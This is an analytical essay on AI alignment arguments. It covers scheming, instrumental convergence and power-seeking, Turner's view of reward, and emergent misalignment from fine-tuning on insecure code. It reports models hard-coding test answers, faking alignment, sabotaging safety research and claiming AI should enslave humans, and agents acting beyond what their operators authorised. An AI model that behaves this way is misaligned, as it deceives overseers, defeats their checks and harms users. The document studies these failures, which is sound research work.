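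*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than jets. The comparison is fair for machines that engineers can test under the conditions they will meet in use, but an AI system, unlike a jet engine, might search for conditions that its tests left out.

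At the same event he said that robots will need a completely new kind of AI to do things they were never trained to do. That is a reasonable ambition, but Byrnes expects the cost and the critic to fail in those situations.

### A cortex without drives

Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the brain-research company Numenta, makes a simpler case in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He thinks the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns a model of the world, while older parts of the brain supply hunger, fear and ambition. A machine that copied only the neocortex would therefore be intelligent without wanting anything. He compares its knowledge to a map, which a general could use to attack an army and a trader to sell goods.

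Hawkins is right that a system that only models the world has no reason to resist being switched off, so the concern does not apply to an artificial cortex on its own. But people would also want the machine to do things, and Hawkins accepts that its makers would then have to give it goals. The finished machine would have a world model and a separate source of motivation, much like LeCun's design, and its makers would face the same question of which goals to give it.

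Even learning may need some motivation. In Hawkins's own theory, the brain learns about objects by moving its senses over them, so something has to decide where to look or touch next. A simple rule for exploring might be harmless, but Hawkins's reassurance applies only to one component of the complete machine that the warning is about.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to a single agent. His design, Comprehensive AI Services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might design a circuit and another might check the design. Building new services would also be a service, so the collection could eventually cover every task that people want done, including AI research, without any system that has lasting aims of its own.

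The alignment concern is much weaker here. A service that stops when it delivers a circuit has little use for power that would only help it next year. It might still cheat within its task, for example by producing a circuit that fools the checker, but another service could look for that.

A defender who wants to bring the concern back has to add a premise about what people will build. Gwern Branwen supplied one in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that systems that choose their own actions will be more useful than passive tools and will learn better, because they can choose what to study and how to use their computing power. A firm that waits for a person to approve every step will lose business to one that doesn't. The services could also behave together in ways that none of them would alone, as in Critch and Krueger's example of automated mines and factories that keep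 expanding.

Drexler showed that very capable AI need not be a dangerous agent, which counts against any warning that treats such an agent as inevitable. He did not say that nobody could build one. How far his argument lowers Carlsmith's figure for the incentives to build agents depends on how much business a firm would lose by keeping its systems bounded.

### General intelligence modelled on animals

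Ali Minai, a computer engineer, also thinks the field has the wrong model of AGI, but his alternative makes him more worried. In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), he treats animals as the only existing example of general intelligence. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment actively and creatively in almost every situation it meets. On this definition, the agent acts on its own behalf, and doing tasks for users is incidental.

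Minai says people want AI to be obedient, honest and transparent, but also want it to solve hard problems in an unpredictable world. He argues that solving such problems requires autonomy, imagination, goals of its own and lifelong learning, which also enable it to deceive and disobey. Continued learning could erode any good behaviour its makers installed. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle and that we should aim for bounded alignment, where an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

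He proposes to do this by making AGI more like animals, so that people can understand it, and by teaching it values in stages from the beginning, as parents teach children. He dislikes the current practice of training a model on everything and then correcting it, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

Minai overstates how much autonomy a useful machine needs. He claims that even a robot waiter would need all thirteen abilities on his list, including the ability to do things humans cannot, although human waiters work without it. He also says that anything less would be worse than useless, which Drexler's services would disprove if they worked. He puts self-preservation at the root of an agent's drives because animals have it, but animals got it from evolution, and a robot that its owner can cheaply replace could do without it. The argument for expecting self-preservation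 anyway is instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on the comparison with animals.

His standard may also be too low for the world he expects, with millions or billions of independent agents. If a million agents each made a hundred decisions a day, and only one decision in a million were unacceptable, there would still be a hundred unacceptable ones every day. That might be tolerable if each did only minor harm, but not if a single one could cause a catastrophe. We accept imperfect behaviour from people and dogs partly because other people can restrain them, and Minai doubts that we could restrain agents much cleverer than ourselves.

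### What agreement across designs proves

The concern also arises for LeCun's agent, for Hawkins's cortex once it has goals, and for Minai's artificial animals. Philosophers of science have argued for decades, under the name of robustness analysis, about whether a conclusion must be right if such different starting points lead to it.

The biologist Richard Levins defended this approach in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Every model of a population leaves something out, so a result might be due to the simplification. Levins therefore advised biologists to build several models that simplify in different ways and to trust the results they share.

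Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that there was no clear reason to count agreement among false models as evidence. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true, but we usually don't know that. The models may agree only because they share an assumption, and that assumption could be false.

Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) gives agreement among models a more modest role. You look for the structure the agreeing models share and state a conditional: if a system has this structure, then, other things equal, it will behave this way. You then have to find out whether the real system has that structure.

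His example concerns predators and prey. In the simplest model, the ratio of predators to prey at equilibrium is

P/V = *br*/*m*,

where *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* is the death rate of the predators, and *b* measures how well predators turn food into offspring. A pesticide that harms both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so predators become scarcer relative to their prey. If you add a limit on the number of prey, the formula changes but the ratio still falls. The result seems to come from the way the two species depend on each other and not from the details of either model. To know whether spraying a particular field will backfire, though, you still have to check that its insects depend on each other in that way.

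The three designs for which the concern returns also share a structure in which the system predicts the consequences of its actions and prefers some to others, and its preferences may differ from ours in situations nobody has tested. Drexler's services mostly lack this structure, at least when considered individually, and the concern is much weaker for them. This contrast suggests that the structure produces the concern. The concern would then be that if an AGI searches widely for the outcomes it scores highest, it will tend to find ones it has scored wrongly. Agreement among designs supports this conditional claim, but it cannot show whether engineers will build AGI that way.

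The three designs are not independent either. LeCun, Hawkins and Minai all model their designs on the brain, and Minai borrows LeCun's description of world models. The criticisms also overlap. In 2025, Byrnes published a reply to another proposal, *The Era of Experience*, under almost the same title as his reply to LeCun. If he is wrong about how learned critics generalise, both replies are weaker.

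A shared assumption can greatly raise the chance that several arguments are all unsound. Suppose each of three arguments has a 20 percent chance of being unsound. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If all three rest on one assumption that has a 15 percent chance of being false, the chance that all three are unsound is at least 15 percent.

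| Arguments for the same conclusion | Chance that all are unsound |
|---|---|
| One argument | 20% |
| Three independent arguments | 0.8% |
| Three that share an assumption with a 15% chance of being false | about 15% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth with a 40% chance of being unsound | about 6% |

With the shared assumption, the second and third arguments together reduce the chance of failure only from 20 to 15 percent. The fourth argument is the weakest on its own, but it reduces that chance by more than half because it doesn't need the assumption.

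The table applies equally to reassurances. LeCun, Hawkins and Drexler describe three different machines, but all three men expect engineers to choose the machine's goals, and to choose well even when a competitor is moving faster. If that expectation is wrong, all three reassurances fail. A fourth architecture that relied on it would add little reassurance, much less than evidence that people could reliably stop a system after its makers had chosen badly.

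## Compare the assumed model with systems that exist

Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote their early warnings when nothing resembled a general intelligence, so they reasoned about imagined designs. Companies now train neural networks that hold conversations, write software and carry out long tasks on their own. Experiments on these networks can test some premises that people could once only argue about, but the results apply to AGI only if it resembles the networks in the relevant respects.

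### Prosaic alignment

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that the field start from existing machine learning. He called an AGI "prosaic" if engineers could build it without a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and he thought there was a better than 10 percent chance that they would build one. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning such a system.

Christiano argued that if AGI is prosaic, we may already know roughly what it looks like, whereas many people had thought useful work would have to wait for that knowledge. He also put a limit on what researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose each possible version of an unknown design detail needs a completely different approach to alignment. If researchers bet on the most likely version, which has probability *p*, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most 1/*p* times as productive.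 If *p* is 25 percent, that is a factor of four, which is a real loss but no reason to do nothing.

He expected danger from reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a high score. An automated company trained this way to maximise profit might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals. Nobody knew how to use the method to make a system carry out human wishes rather than raise an easily calculated number.

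Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann later restated the whole concern for neural networks. In their version, a network learns to exploit faults in its reward and to hide that it does so. It also forms internal goals that carry over to situations unlike its training, and it pursues them by seeking resources and avoiding shutdown. This version depends on what training tends to produce.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

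An AI is scheming if it behaves well in order to gain power later for some other purpose. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith observed that an AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to find one.

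*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything general. Suppose a network has learned its training examples perfectly and now faces 1,000 new yes/no cases. It could answer them in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) ways, all of which fit the training data equally well. Fewer than one in 10¹⁶¹ of these gets at least 900 cases right. If training picked among them at random, it would almost never produce a useful network, yet networks usually answer new cases well.

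Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. It was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums and still did well on others. The counting argument also predicts that larger networks will do worse on new cases because they can represent more wrong functions, but wider networks usually do better.

Networks can represent solutions that fit their training data but fail on new cases. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do so. These "poisoned" networks had nearly perfect training scores but did no better than chance on unseen examples. Ordinary training avoids such solutions. In one comparison, it reached 98.5 percent on unseen examples even though poisoned solutions lay close by.

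Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we know no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a nineteenth-century puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Each method treats different possibilities as equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

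### Counting settings instead of behaviours

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed that it is a mistake to count behaviours, but said his own arguments concerned the many internal settings that can produce each behaviour. In a network with 100 binary settings, for example, memorising the training answers might fix 60 settings and leave 40 free, which gives 2⁴⁰ versions. A general rule might fix only 20 and leave 80 free, which gives 2⁸⁰ versions, about a trillion times as many. Counting in this way predicts that networks will generalise, so the parody doesn't refute it.

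It does make the case for scheming much harder to establish. Someone has to show that more of the possible settings produce schemers than produce well-behaved networks, and nobody understands the space of settings well enough to measure this. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a specification which leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names helpfulness, so it leaves more settings free. But he assumed an AI that could already plan and deceive, and he accepted that counting gives negligible evidence about systems for which scheming isn't a serious possibility. He also acknowledged that deception takes extra computation, which favours honest networks.

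Carlsmith replied that the count is only a starting point for someone who doesn't know what training favours. He imagined that Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we would probably guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that Bob chose golf over the cinema, even though there were many more cinemas than golf courses, wouldn't change that guess much, but learning about his taste in food would. If he is 100 times as likely to choose any given Mexican restaurant as any given Chinese one, the chance that he ate Mexican food rises to about 91 percent.

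Carlsmith agreed that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh the counting argument. The dispute then depends on why networks generalise and whether the same cause makes schemers less likely. If networks generalise because training favours simple solutions, training might also favour schemers with very simple goals.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal, and no one could have told this from its training scores. Putting the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix the problem. Developers can easily correct such a mistake if they know which situation to include in training, but this is harder when the situation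 is one where the system could take power.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their criticism of the counting argument can't justify such a low number, because it removes one reason for worry without showing that training favours honesty. They give only a few lines to evidence against scheming, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, when a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a chance to escape.

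The dispute reopened in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* took a middle position. It treats counting as weak evidence that should carry less weight the further it is from how engineers train real systems. One critic replied that minds with friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds. The author answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but legs are common because selection favours them. Nobody knows how hard it is to make training select for "don't kill us" in the same way.

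### What reward does to a network

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that seize control of their own reward signal as they become more intelligent. Alex Turner, who had earlier proved the power-seeking theorems, objected in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this warning confuses the reward used in training with the trained system's goal.

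In the simplest algorithm of the kind he had in mind, each action changes the network's settings θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in situation *s*, the gradient ∇ is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, α is a small constant and R is the reward. The reward controls how far the settings move. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone want it.

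Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to see that it could press the button itself. Turner expects it not to, because it now cares about rubbish and pressing the button would train it to care about buttons.

This makes one route to disaster less plausible but leaves another open. In a footnote to the essay, Pope says the robot would probably still want to control the button, if only to stop people from changing its values. Turner's reassurance about reward relies on instrumental convergence, which is also why a robot with the wrong values would be dangerous.

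In an exchange with Turner, Christiano accepted that training a system on reward doesn't necessarily make it seek reward, but he thought this didn't answer his own worry about human wishes.

Experiments so far give Turner some support. Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. But language models often cheat on tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to a programming test. Turner counts this as finding an unintended way to score well, which is different from valuing the score itself, though the difference matters little to a user who wanted a working program.

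Turner has become less confident about the prediction. In his 2022 essay, he reasoned that a system would develop other values before it understood what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed this case. His claims also cover only systems that learn habits from reward, not systems that search for high-scoring plans, as LeCun's proposed agent would.

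*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) extended the criticism to much of the field, including Turner himself. He called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers that made them, both on power-seeking. His main claim was narrower than the title suggests. He thought it implausible that merely training larger language models on text, then lightly adjusting them with human feedback, would produce a schemer.

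One commenter agreed but put the probability nearer 5 percent than 0.1 percent. The commenter also asked about training an AI for a very long time on the outcomes of varied tasks until it learned to pursue results in general. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency." Developers have since moved in that direction by training language models on whether their code runs and their answers are correct, and the more they do this, the less Turner's original reassurance applies.

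### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues tested how far the effects of a narrow fault in training can spread. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for alignment and coherence.

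Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others contained dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They trained other versions of the model to find out what caused it.

| Further training | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | No misaligned answers |
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% misaligned on eight selected questions |
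| Secure code | Almost none misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none misaligned |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Far fewer misaligned, but the model obeyed harmful requests more often |
| Insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger | Misaligned almost only when the trigger was present |

The 20 percent figure overstates how often the model went wrong, because Betley and colleagues had selected those eight questions. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent. The effect varied between models, and a version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported rates as high as 50 percent.

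The security class is the most informative control because the code was the same, so bad code alone can't have caused the change. The most likely explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of writer, and the new examples made it more likely to imitate one kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the model starts with a 1 percent probability that it is playing a malicious assistant. A malicious assistant hides a security hole 80 percent of the time, and a decent one does so by accident 2 percent of the time. One example with a hidden hole raises the probability to 29 percent, and a second raises it to 94 percent. If the user asked for the hole, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the probability would stay at 1 percent.

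Later experiments support this explanation. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside affected models that they linked to morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, and weakening it made them better. A few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Another group, which included Anna Soligo and Neel Nanda, produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Their models, some of them very small, gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time.

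Those experiments used deliberately bad training data. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Its researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat, and the model learned to use them. As its cheating increased, it also began to pretend to be aligned and, in one test, tried to sabotage safety research 12 percent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the spread to other bad behavior, although the model still cheated. This fits the explanation about characters, because cheating with permission is less typical of a villain.

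None of the main models of AGI clearly predicted these results. A tool that learns only the task in front of it would have written insecure code and stayed polite about everything else. A utility maximiser hiding its goal would probably not have told its testers that AI should enslave humans. The view that a language model imitates characters fits best, and some people had held it for years, but it did not predict how often the behaviour would occur. Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to rate how surprising possible results would be, and the researchers rated the actual ones highly surprising.

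Yudkowsky said that he would not have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If training a model to write bad code also makes it malicious, its good qualities may be linked too, and training one of them might strengthen the rest. A defender of the warnings can point out that a small fault in the data gave the model aims its developers never intended. Both readings are reasonable. The experiment supports the premise that a system's goals may differ from what its makers want. It does not support the premise that the system will pursue those goals with competence and patience, since the model threatened people in answer to one question in five and could be corrected in an afternoon.

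### The opposite complaint

Some of the people most worried about AGI think that evidence of this kind is barely relevant to it. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that the old warnings concern systems that model the world and plan as people do, but with more power and different values, whereas optimists study language models. Both groups call their subject "AI", but Ruthenis thinks it would take a great deal of evidence to show that language models can become the kind of system the warnings describe.

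He agrees with the optimists that language models do not plot in secret, but he concludes that they are not on the way to AGI, because whatever keeps them from plotting also keeps them from inventing new fields of science. Developers want to remove that limit, and if they succeed, they will also remove what makes the models safe. He imagines an optimist who correctly concludes that today's models are safe, then makes a small design change that invalidates the reasoning, but still believes the conclusion.

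Ruthenis thought language models wouldn't acquire agency even if developers made them a thousand times larger, as long as the training method stayed the same. In 2026, AI agents built on language models repeatedly acted beyond what their operators had authorised. This suggests that a system can stop being the kind he called safe without a new architecture, but it doesn't refute him, since the training method had changed.

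A critic in the comments thought his claim that safety and ability share the same limit was too strong. The critic argued that a language model might be unable to plot within a single step of computation but still do excellent research by writing out its reasoning. If the model could plan only in writing, people could read its plans. The critic saw about a 15 percent chance that AI could automate research and development while still being unable to plot within a single step, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. A third commenter agreed that this would be very good news but said current methods don't guarantee that the written reasoning is the real reasoning.

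The critic also called the title overstated. It is fair to say that polite chatbots are poor evidence about much more powerful systems, but carefully designed experiments on current models can reveal more than watching chatbots does. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but he stood by the more modest claim that we have little evidence for projecting the limits of today's models onto AGI. That claim is much easier to defend, but unlike the title's claim, it doesn't justify ignoring experiments.

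Byrnes gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Foom & Doom*. A language model learns to predict what people write and acts by outputting those predictions, so it picks up human habits, including decent ones. He thinks brains don't work this way. A person can predict what an annoying colleague will say without any urge to say it. The brain-like AGI he expects would choose actions for their results, so it would not inherit human decency just from observing people.

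In his earlier *My AGI Threat Model*, another difference is that the system keeps learning after its release, because otherwise it couldn't pick up an idea in a conversation and use it from then on. Its judgement of what is worth doing would also change, so a test before release would cover only the system as it was when tested. If each day of learning had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously distorting its values, the chance of at least one such distortion within a year would be about 31 percent.

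Language models are therefore weak evidence about the kind of AGI that Byrnes expects, and optimists who rely on their good behaviour should explain why AGI will behave well too. Engineers may not build the kind he expects, though. If AGI turns out to be a language model with more reinforcement learning, his objection is much weaker, but imitation, which he credits for today's good behaviour, would also make up a smaller part of the training.

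*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the optimists' general complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Ruthenis's position is open to the same objection, because if no existing system counts as evidence, nobody can test the warning until it is too late to matter. Defenders of the position must then argue from premises about people and about intelligence in general, which can be disputed in other ways.

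### How much evidence carries over

Christiano argued in 2016 that even if AGI needs new ideas, it will probably use many existing techniques, and whatever makes those techniques hard to align will still need a solution. He thought working on a concrete system was one of the best ways to make progress, even for researchers who were sure that at least one big idea was missing.

How much an experiment should change a forecast depends on how likely AGI is to share the mechanism behind the result. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will be misaligned, and you then see a language model behave well in a test. If AGI shares the mechanism, and the good behaviour is three times as likely when AGI will be aligned as when it will be misaligned, your estimate should fall to 12.5 percent. If AGI doesn't share the mechanism, your estimate should stay at 30 percent. Equally strong evidence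 from bad behaviour would raise your estimate to about 56 percent if AGI shares the mechanism, and leave it at 30 percent if it doesn't. The table averages the two cases, assuming that the test result doesn't affect how likely AGI is to share the mechanism.

| Chance that AGI shares the mechanism | Estimate after good behaviour | Estimate after bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 54% |
| 50% | 21% | 43% |
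| 10% | 28% | 33% |

Someone who uses the last row to discount a language model's good behaviour must also use it to discount the emergent misalignment seen in the insecure-code experiments. An optimist who cites helpful chatbots as evidence about AGI can't dismiss those experiments because they involve only language models. The chance that a result applies to AGI can differ between experiments, but only for a reason that concerns the mechanism. Emergent misalignment probably depends on having learned from human writing, so it tells us little about an agent that learns from video and its own actions. The CoinRun result needs only a reward that fits two goals equally well during training, and an agent of almost any design could face that.

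## Judge a claim about how many breakthroughs remain

People often describe the distance between today's AI and AGI as a number of missing breakthroughs. Someone who thinks AGI is near will say that one is left, or none. Someone who thinks it is remote will say that several are, and may add that nobody needs to worry yet. These numbers are hard to compare because each speaker may have a different finish line and a different idea of what a breakthrough is. Five questions help, and they work best in this order:

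1. What does the speaker count as AGI?
2. What does the speaker count as a breakthrough?
3. Which missing ability would each breakthrough supply?
4. Could more computing power supply that ability instead?
5. What result would prove the claim wrong?

### Two probabilities from one interview

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* records two estimates, made in August 2019 under different definitions, of the chance that the techniques of the day would lead to AGI. Gleave, an AI safety researcher who was then a PhD student at Berkeley, gave a 10–20 percent chance that small variants of those techniques would be enough, meaning that researchers already had the right algorithms and needed only a few tricks and more computing power. He gave a 40–50 percent chance that a typical AI researcher of 2019 could read a PhD thesis describing AGI and understand it without too much work.

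Using the midpoints of his ranges, Gleave gave about 15 percent to a small step, about 30 percent to new algorithms that need no deep new theory, and the remaining 55 percent or so to something more radical, like a whole new field of mathematics. A person with exactly his beliefs could therefore report a 15 percent chance that no breakthrough remains if new algorithms count as breakthroughs, or a 45 percent chance if they don't.

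Gleave thought that someone in the 1970s could probably have understood a thesis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. If so, the next forty years of work on neural networks contained no breakthroughs by the looser standard. That standard is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains. It is a better guide to whether safety researchers can prepare, because they can start studying a design they would understand.

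### Ten abilities and one breakthrough

The most explicit recent count comes from two linked publications of October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on human test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without drawing on that research.

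The tests resemble those that psychologists give to people. A system might have to retell a story, rotate a shape mentally or clap back a rhythm. One test is to ask for the key strategy in Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened, and see whether the system invents an answer.

In the companion article, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, asked how large an advance each gap would need. Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition. They used three grades:

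- business-as-usual research and engineering, which is incremental;
- a standard breakthrough, about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024;
- a paradigm shift, about as large as the pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Advance still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Already at human level |
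| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Already at human level |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Already at human level |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Business as usual |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Standard breakthrough |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Business as usual |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Business as usual |
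| Speed | 3 | 3 | Business as usual |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Long-term memory storage, also called continual learning, is the ability to keep learning from new experience. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it cannot absorb what a user tells it on Monday and build on it on Friday. Khoja and Hiscott concluded that reaching AGI would take one standard breakthrough plus ordinary engineering.

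They supported most of the grades with trends. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent in 2025, while people average 88.9 percent. They attributed the remaining gap in reasoning to poor perception, because leading models do 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when the pictures are described in words. GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30 percent of the questions in one test of factual recall, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, which suggests developers can already reduce the problem.

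The evidence is thinnest for understanding how the physical world behaves. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott would still not be surprised if ordinary engineering produced large improvements. LeCun has founded a company on the belief that this understanding requires a new architecture. If he is right, at least two breakthroughs remain.

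Even a careful grader should be unsure of a count of exactly one breakthrough. If each of the six business-as-usual grades has a 90 percent chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all six are correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The errors are probably correlated, since poor vision contributes to several of the gaps, and correlation raises the chance that all six grades are correct. But the expected number of additional breakthroughs is 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 in either case.

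To their credit, Khoja and Hiscott made a claim that could turn out to be wrong. They treat a score above 95 percent as reaching AGI. They would have counted too few breakthroughs if a model learned continually but stayed well below that score because researchers had run out of ideas about vision, and too many if a model passed 95 percent without any new idea about memory. Nobody seems to have published the scores that would settle the question. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

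### What the score leaves out

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He replaces it with a family of means,

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where the *sᵢ* are the scores for the *n* abilities and a lower *p* penalises weak abilities more heavily. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 drops from 58 percent (the figure in the definition's first version) to 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

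His point about weak abilities is right, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still be crippled by amnesia. Raising GPT-5's storage score from 0 to 30 percent would add only 3 points to the average but lift the geometric mean from 16 percent to about 55 percent.

But the 24 percent figure is no more objective than the average. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been half as large. His method shows that one gap can matter enormously, but it cannot measure how close GPT-5 is to AGI.

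The definition has a more basic problem in how it treats workarounds. Developers compensate for missing memory by giving a model very long inputs or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and say that searching documents is no substitute for integrated memory. They have practical reasons, since long inputs take a lot of computation and don't scale to weeks of experience. But if a system passed every memory test by searching stored documents, denying it the points would make the definition depend on how the system works inside. A definition based on abilities should count any method that works.

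*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in the definition, which leaves out the ability to act independently and doesn't say whether a system must use its abilities unprompted. Other definitions require more. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a standard by which you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and he thinks AI clearly hasn't met it. A system could score 100 percent on the ten abilities and still fail both tests, for example because it can't run a project without supervision.

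AGI may not be the right threshold for alignment concerns. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that plan, understand power and excel at a few tasks that help them gain it, and these systems might have serious gaps elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including one that can wage cyberwar and one that can keep itself running and defend its existence. A missing breakthrough in memory is reassuring about those systems only if they need that kind of memory.

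### Continual learning in late 2026

Training a finished network on new material tends to erase some of what it learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is one reason developers freeze their models. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the problem "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

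In October 2026 two Google researchers, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, presented a method they compare to sleep. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it works. While the model is awake, it holds new information in fast, temporary components. It then stops taking input and moves that information into previously unused parts of the network, so the new facts don't overwrite old ones. Finally it "dreams" by generating practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, filtering them, and training on the ones that pass. In one test, a model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. The test of mathematical reasoning used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

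Other groups have reported progress on parts of the problem. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented events set in 2030 to 2035, which no model could have seen, and trained existing models on synthetic news articles and questions about those events. Inc. Russia reports that one model then answered 79 percent of questions correctly, compared with 54 percent for an alternative method. The updated models were sometimes worse than a simple database search at recalling exact numbers. The researchers have not tested the method on a continuous stream of real news.

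In November a group from six American universities had a model edit its own settings. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Continual learning requires such gains to accumulate, but these did not, because each session started again from the original model. Nobody had independently replicated the result.

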